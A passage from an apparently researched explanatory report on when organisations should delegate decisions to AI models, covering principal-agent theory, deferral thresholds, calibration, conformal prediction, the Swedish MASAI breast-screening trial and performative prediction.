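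In Holmström's approach, from around 1980, the agent chooses from a limited set of actions. Suppose a hospital manager has to set a surgeon's operating time on a scale from 0 to 1. The surgeon knows how much his patients need but always wants 0.2 more. The manager knows only that every level of need is equally likely, and her loss is the square of the gap between the time he gets and the time needed. If the surgeon chooses freely, he overshoots by 0.2, and her average loss is 0.04. If she fixes the time at 0.5, her average loss is 0.083. If she lets him choose anything up to 0.8, her average loss is 0.029, because the cap limits his overshooting when need is high and she still benefits from his knowledge when need is lower.

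Now suppose the manager knows that the need lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Her average loss from fixing the time at 0.5 is now only 0.003, while her loss from the surgeon's free choice is still 0.04, so she shouldn't give him any discretion. Discretion is worth more when the agent has more private information and less when his aims differ more from the principal's. In this example, free choice beats a fixed rule only if the surgeon's bias is less than about 0.29 times the width of the range in which the need might lie. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises a similar conclusion from Dessein (2002), that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

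A points score has no aims of its own, but it can be biased in the same sense. The hospital model that predicted cost instead of need was in effect an agent whose aims differed somewhat from the hospital's, and more accurate cost predictions would not have narrowed the difference. An AI system can also gain effective authority without anyone delegating it. *Behavioural feasible set* argues that this happens when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off on the result.

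The surgeon in this example already knows how much time his patients need, but the agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has to work to get his information. Taking away that agent's authority can lead him to gather less of the private information that was the reason for consulting him.

### When a more accurate AI serves the organisation worse

In Athey and colleagues' model, a more accurate AI reduces the human's effort whether the human or the AI makes the final decision. Even a human with the final say has less reason to examine the case, because he can fall back on the AI's suggestion.

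The table gives an example with quadratic effort costs. The AI finds the organisation's best option, worth 1 to the organisation, with the probability in the left column. The human's favourite option is worth 0.8 to the organisation, and the organisation's best option is worth half as much to him as his own favourite. "Effort" is the probability that he informs himself.

| AI finds the best option | Effort if human decides | Effort if AI decides | Payoff if human decides | Payoff if AI decides |
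|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

In this example, an AI that finds the best option less than 75% of the time leaves the organisation worse off than having none. Improving it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the payoff whoever decides. Authority should pass to the AI once it succeeds more than two thirds of the time, but at that point the organisation would still be better off without it. (The working paper's own shortcut for quadratic costs inverts the ratio of the two effort levels and would always favour AI authority. The figures here come directly from its payoff formulas.)

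The result holds only if the human's aims are close to the organisation's and his effort depends strongly on the AI. If his favourite option were worth little to the organisation, his putting in less effort would hardly matter, and a better AI would always help. The example also favours the human by assuming that he always informs himself when he has no AI. If he often stayed ignorant, the AI could contribute more.

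Athey and colleagues also show that a deliberately biased AI can sometimes help an organisation. If the human has the final say and the AI tends to suggest options that he especially dislikes, he works harder to avoid depending on it. They call this "antagonistic AI". An "unreliable AI", in their terms, makes the decisions itself, but the organisation keeps it less accurate than it could be so that people stay alert. Both ideas depend on the human knowing how good the AI is and responding in a calculated way. A doctor who notices that a tool often gives bad suggestions might just stop reading them.

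An early test seemed to support the theory. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to choose among 44 job applicants based on their mathematical ability, which he could check against their results in an international skills survey. He randomly gave the recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which type they had. Recruiters with the good AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the weaker one. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

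His formal model leads to the same conclusion, partly because it assumes that a person who makes an effort is always right. A useless AI therefore produces perfect decisions, because nobody relies on it. Suppose instead that an AI is right 95% of the time, and a person dislikes the effort of checking its answer as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. The person won't check, and accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. But the person is better off, and an organisation that paid for their time might be too.

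*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised 2026) reports a larger experiment that found the same drop in effort but supports a different conclusion. Paid online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and some saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. Overall, though, showing the AI's assessment reduced the average time per statement only from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The benefit of the AI's information outweighed the lost effort, so there was no case for withholding it in this setting.

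The results of the two experiments can both be right, because in the theory the answer depends on how strongly effort responds. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals but did an artificial version of their job, and the fact-checkers were members of the public who earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Neither experiment tested a deliberately biased AI, so antagonistic AI remains a theoretical possibility.

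Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They projected this from how people responded to GPT-4o's assessments and did not run a new trial. The estimate also treats every error as equally serious, so expected loss is the same as the error rate. The two models could compare quite differently on a task with rare but very serious mistakes.

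### Delegating under uncertainty about the AI

Athey and colleagues assume that the organisation knows how good the AI is and how far everyone's aims differ. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In this paper's model, the principal is unsure how accurate the AI's beliefs are, what the AI values, and what reach it has, meaning the decisions it can get into and the options it has in them.

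They first ask when the principal should be willing to hand over any decision at all, whatever it concerns. Even if the AI shares her values, she must trust its beliefs completely, so that whenever she learns it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect the same. If its values may differ from hers, she must also come to share its preferences once she learns its beliefs and values. Hardly any real system would qualify. The conditions for handing over only one kind of decision are much weaker. Across the gambles she might face, the principal adds up what she would lose if the AI took bad ones or turned down good ones, weights each loss by how likely she thinks it is, and compares the total with her expected loss from deciding herself. This is the expected-loss rule again, with her doubts about the AI included in the probabilities.

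In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides, she opens it every time and averages 2. Bob learns one of the two values that are not in the box. If he wanted what she wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But half the time he values the contents at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less, so he opens some boxes she would leave shut if she knew what he knows, and leaves shut some she would open. Her average falls to 1.92. She should keep the decision, because his different values lower her average by 0.42, which is more than the 0.33 his information adds.

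Access to more options can reverse such a result. Suppose Alice and Bob share beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five, including the two best. If each box is equally likely to come up, she averages 0.67 and he averages 1.9, so she would gain from delegating even if he charged her a fee of 1. Wider access can also make delegation worse. An AI that negotiates contracts automatically may enter larger and riskier deals than a person would, and could leave its owner worse off even if it makes each choice well.

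Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the AI both maximise expected utility, but they admit that AI systems based on neural networks may not. Nobody has yet used their method to decide whether to deploy a real system. Doing so would require probabilities for what the AI values, which is the thing a principal is least likely to know.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of the manager and the surgeon but assumes that the manager has no idea how likely each level of need is. She chooses the rule whose worst case is least bad, an approach called minimax regret. By this standard, the cap at 0.8 is no better than free choice, because at some levels of need the surgeon still overshoots by the full 0.2. If the rule can't involve chance, her best option is to let the surgeon choose freely when his bias is at most half the length of the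 scale, and otherwise to fix the decision at the midpoint.

The manager can use chance to compromise between fixing the time and letting the surgeon choose it. With a bias of 0.5, the best rule without chance has a worst-case loss of 0.25. Fixing the time at 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise letting the surgeon choose anything from 0.5 to 1, lowers that loss to 0.19. The best rule using chance lowers it to about 0.17. It always allows a default of about 0.41, never allows anything between 0.41 and 0.59, and sometimes allows a range above that gap. A surgeon who wants only slightly more than the default has to accept it, while one with a strong case can sometimes go well above it. He and colleagues compare this with how companies approve investment, where a project must clear a hurdle before its manager gets a much larger budget.

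The proof assumes squared losses, a decision that is a single number, an agent who knows exactly what is needed, and a bias that always runs in the same direction, with a maximum size the principal knows. An AI could be biased in either direction. A court would also have trouble explaining to a defendant that his judge had less discretion than usual because of a random draw. The default and the gap are easier to adopt, but the guarantee no longer holds without the randomness.

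An AI's accuracy may also vary unpredictably between tasks that look alike. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares such a system to a bridge in which safe 2-metre spans alternate with dangerous 8-metre ones. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. An institution that tests an AI on benchmark questions may similarly underestimate how unreliable its staff will find it.

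In the formal version, the AI has the right answers at random points along a line of possible tasks and estimates the answers between them. If there are λ points per unit of length, the average gap between points is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ, because longer gaps cover more of the line. The expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the error calculated from the average gap. A user who cannot tell where the gaps are should adopt the AI only if he can tolerate an error of that size. Doubling λ halves the expected error, but long gaps remain just as long relative to the average. Gans offers this as a reason benchmark scores can improve steadily while surprising failures continue.

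He assumes that the points fall evenly along the line, but a real AI model probably has whole regions of poor coverage, such as rare diseases or new laws. He cites experiments in which AI helped with some tasks and hurt with others that seemed similar, but nobody has tested whether the error users experience is about double the naive figure. His model can be used to calculate the value of knowing where the gaps are. If the stakes are just high enough that a user gains nothing by relying on the AI for everything, being able to see how reliable it is on each task, and using it only where it is reliable enough, would give them, on average, about a third of what they would gain from a perfect AI.

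## Letting the model decide easy cases and pass on the uncertain ones

If an institution can tell where its model is unreliable, it can give those cases to people and let the model decide the rest. After the model makes a prediction, a second calculation estimates how likely that prediction is to be wrong. If the estimate is above a threshold, a person decides the case instead. The estimate is the hardest part to get right, because a model can be accurate overall and still give a poor indication of which of its answers are wrong.

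### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100, a review costs 2, and reviewers err in 5% of cases. Sending a case to a reviewer then costs 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 on average. Leaving it to the model costs 100 times the probability that the model is wrong, so the institution should send the case to a reviewer whenever that probability is above 7%. The threshold would be 2% if reviewers never erred and 22% if they erred in 20% of cases. A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold assumes that its own reviewers are equally accurate and equally expensive.

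Letting a model decide easy cases and pass on the uncertain ones is a version of Chow's rule. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow was working on machines that could either name a printed character or reject it. His rule accepts the most probable answer if its chance of being wrong is below the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error. If the probabilities are right, no other rule that rejects as many cases makes fewer errors.

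The table applies the rule to 1,000 cases. The model's chance of error per case is 1% in 600 of them, 5% in 200, 10% in 100 and 30% in the remaining 100.

| Cases sent to reviewers | Cases left to the model | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 56 | 0 | 5,600 |
| Those at 30% | 900 | 26 | 5 | 3,300 |
| Those at 10% and 30% | 800 | 16 | 10 | 3,000 |
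| Those at 5%, 10% and 30% | 600 | 6 | 20 | 3,400 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 50 | 7,000 |

Researchers usually describe this trade-off with two numbers, coverage and risk. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the model decides, and risk as the share of those that it gets wrong. Under the cheapest policy here, coverage is 80% and risk is 2%. Deferring the cases that the model gets wrong 5% of the time as well would halve the risk to 1%, and an institution that monitored only the model would count that as progress. But reviewers are no better than the model on those cases, so the total number of errors would still be 26, and the institution would have paid for 200 more reviews.

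Dividing cases this way depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the model reports a 6% chance of error on a group of cases, but the true rate is 12%. The reported figure is below the threshold, so the model decides all of these cases, at an average cost of 12 each, when review would have cost 7. Over 1,000 such cases, the institution loses an extra 5,000 and makes 120 wrong decisions where reviewers would have made 50. It may not find out for a long time, because nobody reviews the cases the model decides.

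The same mistake does no damage further from the threshold. A model that reports 1% when the true figure is 2%, or 20% when it is 40%, is just as overconfident, but the cases still go to the right place. An institution with limited data should therefore check the model's probabilities most carefully near the threshold.

### Estimating the chance of error

The basic check for calibration is to take cases not used to fit the model, group them by the probability the model gave, and count how often it was wrong in each group. This needs a lot of data. If a group has 50 cases and the true error rate is 12%, there is a 13% chance of seeing three errors or fewer, which would seem to confirm a reported rate of 6%.

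An institution can often correct a miscalibrated model without refitting it. *LoMASA* (2026) reports that modern neural networks often need such correction and describes temperature scaling as a simple fix. The method converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a single number fitted on held-back cases, and converts the result back. If that number is 1.38, a reported 94% chance of being right (log-odds of 2.75) becomes 88% (log-odds of 1.99), so the estimated chance of error rises from 6% to 12%. The same correction turns a reported 1% chance of error into about 3.5%.

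One number cannot correct a model that is overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. Agarwal and colleagues instead sorted GPT-4o's scores from their fact-checking experiment into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. They had almost 42,000 labelled statements, about 210 per bin, and few hospitals have 42,000 confirmed outcomes for a single decision.

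For deferral, a model's error estimates must be right on average and must also separate the risky cases from the safe ones. In the table's example, a model that reported a 5.6% chance of error on every case would be perfectly calibrated, but it would send no cases to a reviewer, at a cost of 5,600 instead of 3,000.

Another way to estimate reliability is to fit several models to the same task, using different samples of the data or different random starting points, and see how far they disagree. Such a group is called an ensemble. Take two patients for whom five models give an average risk of 18%. For the first patient all five models say 18%, while for the second they say 4%, 5%, 6%, 30% and 45%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with average probability *p̄* splits into two parts:

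*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across the models.

For the second patient this is 0.148 = 0.120 + 0.028, so disagreement between the models accounts for about a fifth of the uncertainty. More data on similar patients could reduce that part, whereas under the formula all of the first patient's uncertainty comes from chance. The second patient is therefore the better one to pass to a doctor, even though both have the same average risk. The models in an ensemble learn from the same records, however, so if those records leave out a type of patient, all five may give the same wrong number.

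### Conformal prediction and what its guarantee covers

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct answer. It does not rely on the model's own probabilities.

A hospital could have a model produce a set of possible diagnoses for each patient, aiming for 90% coverage, which means that 90% of the sets contain the true diagnosis. It could hold back 99 past cases with known outcomes and score how badly the model did on each, for example by taking one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It then finds the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score is no larger than that. If the set contains a single diagnosis, the model decides, and otherwise the case goes to a doctor.

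The guarantee holds if the 99 past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 cases could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. In general, with *n* past cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the hospital uses the score ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces large sets, so doctors end up with most of the cases.

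The 90% is an average over cases, however, so it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for every patient. If 900 of every 1,000 patients have a common condition and their sets are right 95% of the time, the sets for the other 100 could be right only 45% of the time and the average would still be 90%. A hospital can calibrate separately for groups it knows about, if it has enough past cases in each. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual without further assumptions about how much similar patients have in common, because nobody has records of many patients exactly like any given one.

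Because the 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, the error rate on the cases the model decides can be much higher than 10%. Suppose that in half of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the prediction set contains both answers. Those sets cannot be wrong, so all 100 permitted misses can fall on the 500 cases with a single answer, which are the ones the model decides. Its error rate on them would be 20%, nearly three times the 7% threshold, and the 90% guarantee would still hold.

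*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* chooses a threshold with a certified error rate among the cases the model keeps, which is the right quantity to target. The certificate must allow for chance in the calibration data. If a model made 8 errors in 200 retained cases, the observed rate is 4%, but the true rate could be about 7% at the usual 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best-looking one requires a further margin.

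Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in the institutions that most want the guarantee. A lender or court sees outcomes only for the people it accepted or released, a problem called selective labels. It can therefore calibrate only on those people, and new applicants or defendants are not exchangeable with them. Exchangeability also fails when the world changes after calibration.

### Comparing the model with the person

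The 7% threshold assumed that reviewers err in 5% of cases whatever the case. In practice they find some cases much harder than others. Learning to defer estimates both the model's error and the person's on each case, and defers when

100 × P(model wrong) > 2 + 100 × P(person wrong).

If the model has a 15% chance of error on a case and the reviewer has a 20% chance, the expected loss is 15 if the model decides and 22 if the case goes to review. The model should therefore decide, even though 15% is above the old threshold. If the model's chance of error is 6% and the reviewer's is 1%, the expected loss is 6 without review and 3 with it, so the case should go to the reviewer.

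Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 version fits the model and the deferral rule together, treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model can then do worse on cases that people will handle in order to do better on the ones it keeps. This approach requires more data, because the institution needs both past cases with known outcomes and a record of what people decided on them. That record becomes outdated when the staff change.

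A learned rule for choosing which cases to defer may add little. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compared such a rule with simply deferring the answers to which a small language model gave the lowest probability. Deferred prompts, from a set of 1,218, went to a larger model. At each of four deferral rates, the learned rule changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.4 percentage points. The small model was right where the larger one was wrong on only 100 prompts, so the learned rule had little room to improve the results. It would have more room with human reviewers if their errors differed more from the model's, as they may.

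Agarwal and colleagues also object that learning to defer treats people's accuracy on a case as fixed, when it may change with what people are told and which cases they expect to receive. The researchers therefore measured how often people judged a statement correctly at each probability of its being true that the AI displayed. An AI that gives probability *x* is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, and the best policy automates the cases where this exceeds people's accuracy.

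It did so when the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. At 0.5, where the AI's prediction was no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was close to 0 or 1, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. A second experiment tested five policies on new participants. The table also includes the AI's accuracy without any people.

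| Policy | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals from the AI | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

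Dividing the cases worked better than advising people on all of them. It also cut the average labour across all statements from 45 seconds to 20 seconds per statement. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's probability made no detectable difference. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues, similarly found that the best design gave cases to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the AI's predictions could be corrected.

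Human review is likely to add less accuracy as models improve. With GPT-4o, the best policy left 45.5% of statements to people and was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than full automation, avoiding about five errors for every 100 statements people checked. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Agarwal and colleagues project that people would get 13.9% of statements and add 0.4 points, avoiding about three errors per 100 checks. If each error cost 100 and each review cost 2, human review would barely be worth paying for.

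Some designers show people how uncertain the model is and let them decide when to rely on it, instead of setting a threshold. The results are mixed. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested 201 online participants on identifying plants and animals. Showing them the AI's probabilities along with its suggestions raised their accuracy from 52% to 57%, but the AI's first suggestion alone was right 59% of the time. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), 95 people estimated rents with a model's help. Displaying the model's uncertainty moved their estimates closer to its prediction, even when the display showed that the model was very unsure.

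### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a cautious form of deferral on real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and breast radiologists are scarce. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in the southwest of the country randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

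In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program therefore determined how many radiologists read each scan, but at least one read every scan. The 0.7% of scans that received no score went to standard double reading. The makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of scans would get each score, but only 7.2% of the scans in the trial scored 10, so fewer got a second reader than the design implied.

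| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers caught by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than standard double reading (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and needed 44% fewer readings. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, the cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They are the closest available measure of the cases screening missed. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support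 and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group, and the confidence interval stays just inside that limit. This is good evidence that halving the reading did not let many more cancers through. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be chance, so the result does not establish that fewer got through, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases".

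Counting cancers found at screening and afterwards, the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so AI support probably led to many of the 65 extra cancers being found earlier than they would have been without it. A few might never have harmed the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest kind of early tumour, where overdiagnosis is most likely, but it would take a longer follow-up to tell how many women benefited from earlier diagnosis.

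The trial also didn't test the triage separately from the other help the radiologists got. They could see the risk score, and for scans scoring 8 or more they could switch on marks over suspicious areas after a first look. Removing a second reader is unlikely to uncover more cancers by itself, so the extra detections probably came from the scores and marks, and the reduced workload from the triage. The radiologists also used their own judgment. They were told to call back women whose scans were in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back 39% of them.

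MASAI took place in one country, with one AI product and one make of scanner. Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two readers and detection was 4% higher, with an interval from no change to 9%. AI reading alone found 2% fewer cancers than the two radiologists, with an interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. The review pools these trials with a Korean one but advises against using the pooled figure, because the studies addressed different questions. No scan in MASAI was left to the program alone, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if one were.

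### Language models' stated confidence

A confidence estimate for a language model's answer can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words as it generates them, or from a number it gives when asked how sure it is. The stated number is more convenient, and for many commercial models it is the only one customers can get.

The probability a model writes in its answer has often been less reliable than the one taken from its word probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues obtained both from GPT-4o for the same kind of statements. The model classified 73.3% of statements correctly using word probabilities and 67.5% using written ones. Calling every statement true would have scored about 66%. Word probabilities are not readily available from newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers had to use the written ones, which often appeared to be rounded. Rounding matters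 for deferral because a model that writes only 5% or 10% cannot separate a case at 6% from one at 7%. The written probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol still led to 80% accuracy without web access and 86% with it.

A more accurate model's stated confidence is not necessarily more trustworthy. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading language models for the probability that their answers were right. They graded the replies with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. For example, a model that is right three times out of four but always states 100% confidence scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.19 from guessing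 at random among four options and always stating 25%.

Current designs mostly correct a model's raw confidence score before using it. *LoMASA*, a sales assistant that prepares quotes for businesses, calibrates the probabilities a small model gives to each option and sets thresholds to meet a target error rate. It passes uncertain cases to a slower model and then to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral* asks small models to write a confidence score and recalibrates it on held-back questions before choosing a threshold.

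An institution that lets a language model decide the cases the model is confident about should give no weight to a stated confidence of 95% until it has checked that figure against outcomes on its own cases. It should repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model. Most of the recent tests of stated confidence used multiple-choice or true-or-false questions with known answers. These differ greatly from loan or discharge decisions, where the truth may take years to appear and the person who receives a deferred case may also be wrong.

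### Cases that confidence does not catch

A model can be most confident about cases unlike any in its training data. For example, a regression for the risk of a surgical complication might be fitted to patients aged 20 to 60, with log-odds that are −4 at age 20 and rise by 0.1 a year. At 60 the predicted risk is 50%, and the model is as uncertain as it can be. At 90 the predicted risk is 95%, so the reported chance of error is about 5%, below the 7% threshold. The model would decide the 90-year-old's case without review, even though its data included no one over 60. Recalibrating on patients under 60 would not reveal the fault. The institution needs a separate check on whether a case resembles the training data, and the simplest is a rule that sends everyone over 60 to a surgeon.

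A similar failure occurs in ordinary cases when a person knows something the model doesn't. In Meehl's broken-leg example, the model would be confident, so a rule that passes on only uncertain cases would not send this one to the person who knows about the injury. The more cases an institution automates, the fewer chances its staff have to notice such facts. Sending people a small random sample of the confident cases would at least show how often this happens.

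People also miss relevant differences between cases when they choose which ones to hand over. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study a person who gives some decisions to a machine without checking the result. She can sort cases only by what she can see, so she has to make the same choice for all cases that look identical to her, even if the machine could tell them apart.

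Suppose half of a hospital's patients are on dialysis and need 20 units of a drug. The others need 10 units if they have a blood marker and none if they don't, and half of each group has the marker. The doctor knows who is on dialysis but not who has the marker, while the software sees only the marker. If harm grows with the square of the dosing error, the most accurate software averages the two groups' needs, recommending 15 units for patients with the marker and 10 for those without. Its average loss is 62.5 in each group. The doctor would never use it, because she can give dialysis patients exactly 20 units and everyone else 5, for an average loss of 0 in the first group and 25 in the second.

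Suppose the software recommends 10 units and 0 instead. Its average loss on its own doubles to 125, but the doctor can hand over everyone who is not on dialysis, and together they make no errors. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best machine for a team can be better than the best standalone machine by an arbitrarily large margin, and that finding it is computationally hard in general. A natural shortcut is to release a tool, see where people use it, and refit it for those cases. In their simulations this often performed well but did not always find the best design. It could not begin in the dialysis example, because no doctor would use the first version.

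Reviewers' time is limited too. In the example with 1,000 cases, the policy with the lowest total cost sends 200 to reviewers. If they can handle only 100, the institution should give them the cases with a 30% chance of error and leave those with a 10% chance to the model, which raises the total cost from 3,000 to 3,300. Each missing review adds 3 to the total, so hiring more reviewers is worthwhile as long as the extra cost per review is below 3.

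Filling reviewers' time completely is also a mistake, because cases don't arrive evenly. In the standard simple model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1 divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals. If a team can decide 100 cases a day and receives 80, each case takes a twentieth of a day on average, including the wait. If it receives 99, each takes a full day. The load is also likely to jump when something unusual happens, because a well-designed model should then defer more cases.

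The cases that reach reviewers are also harder than the ones used to measure their 5% error rate. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' first experiment were right on 73.5% of all statements but on only 62% of those where the AI gave a probability of 0.5. If reviewers err in 15% of the deferred cases, the expected loss from a review is 17 instead of 7, and the model should keep the cases where it has a 10% chance of error. An institution that sets its threshold before automating anything will usually have only the lower error rate, so it needs to measure its reviewers again once the model has taken over the easy cases.

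## What happens when the world the model learned from changes

Forecast weights, deferral thresholds and calibration checks are all based on past cases. If new cases differ, an institution can get all of these right for the old cases and still give its model too much authority. The harm depends on what has changed and how soon somebody notices.

### Four kinds of change

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model made 56 errors. Suppose 200 of the easiest cases are replaced by 100 with a 10% chance of error and 100 with a 30% chance. The model now makes 94 errors, although it is as accurate as before on each kind of case. Refitting wouldn't help much. The institution needs more reviewers, because the number of cases worth deferring has doubled from 200 to 400. A change in the mix of cases does more damage when the new cases are unlike the training data, such as the surgical patients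 over 60.

The outcome can also become more or less common. Cardiovascular disease has been getting rarer in English primary care, and *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a risk model slightly over-predicted risk for patients assessed later in its data. If the people who get the disease still look the same as before, we can correct the predictions by multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor. When the rate falls from 20% to 10%, that factor is (0.1/0.9) / (0.2/0.8) = 0.44, so a patient the model puts at 50% has a risk of 31%.

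Parameter drift needs a different repair. If a new drug for heart failure reaches more patients each year, a diagnosis of heart failure adds less over time to the risk of dying. A model fitted before the drug was introduced gives the diagnosis too much weight, and lowering every patient's predicted risk by the same factor would make the predictions worse for people without heart failure.

Covid was an abrupt structural change for hospitals, which had to treat a disease that no earlier record contained and postponed much of their other work. Models fitted before the pandemic "performed unpredictably in the new environment", according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. The pandemic also changed the mix of patients and how often they died, so a hospital could not tell from a rise in its model's error rate alone which repair the model needed.

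### When people respond to the model

Some statistical relationships change because someone acts on them. Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds expectations. As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, the data will follow the line

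unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits well and implies that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%. But if a government tries this, people come to expect 6% inflation and unemployment goes back to 5%. The line's intercept of 6 depended on people expecting 2% inflation, and the policy changed what they expected.

Lucas's critique applies only where people can respond. A tumour does not react to a hospital's cutoff score for calling patients back, but loan applicants may well change their behaviour if they know the score at which a bank refuses them. Lucas wanted economists to model the aims and constraints behind people's behaviour, because these might stay the same when policy changes. This helps only if that model is right, which is also uncertain.

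Perdomo and colleagues developed a machine-learning counterpart in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Using a model with parameters θ produces a new distribution of data, *D*(θ). The model is stable if refitting it to *D*(θ) gives θ again. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own use would produce.

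In a hypothetical group of hospital patients, 40% would deteriorate without extra care. Nurses give more care when the predicted risk, θ, is higher, so the share who deteriorate is 0.40 − 0.5θ. The first model predicts 40%, the nurses respond, and only 20% deteriorate. The hospital refits the model, which now predicts 20%. The nurses ease off and 30% deteriorate. Further refits predict 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the process settles at 26.7%, where prediction and outcome agree.

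*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) shows that repeated refitting settles down like this if the data's sensitivity to the model is less than γ/β, where γ is the least curvature of the loss function and β limits how fast its slope can change. With squared error the ratio is 1 in this example, so a one-point change in the prediction must move the outcome by less than one point. If it moved the outcome by exactly one point, the model would alternate between 40% and 0% forever.

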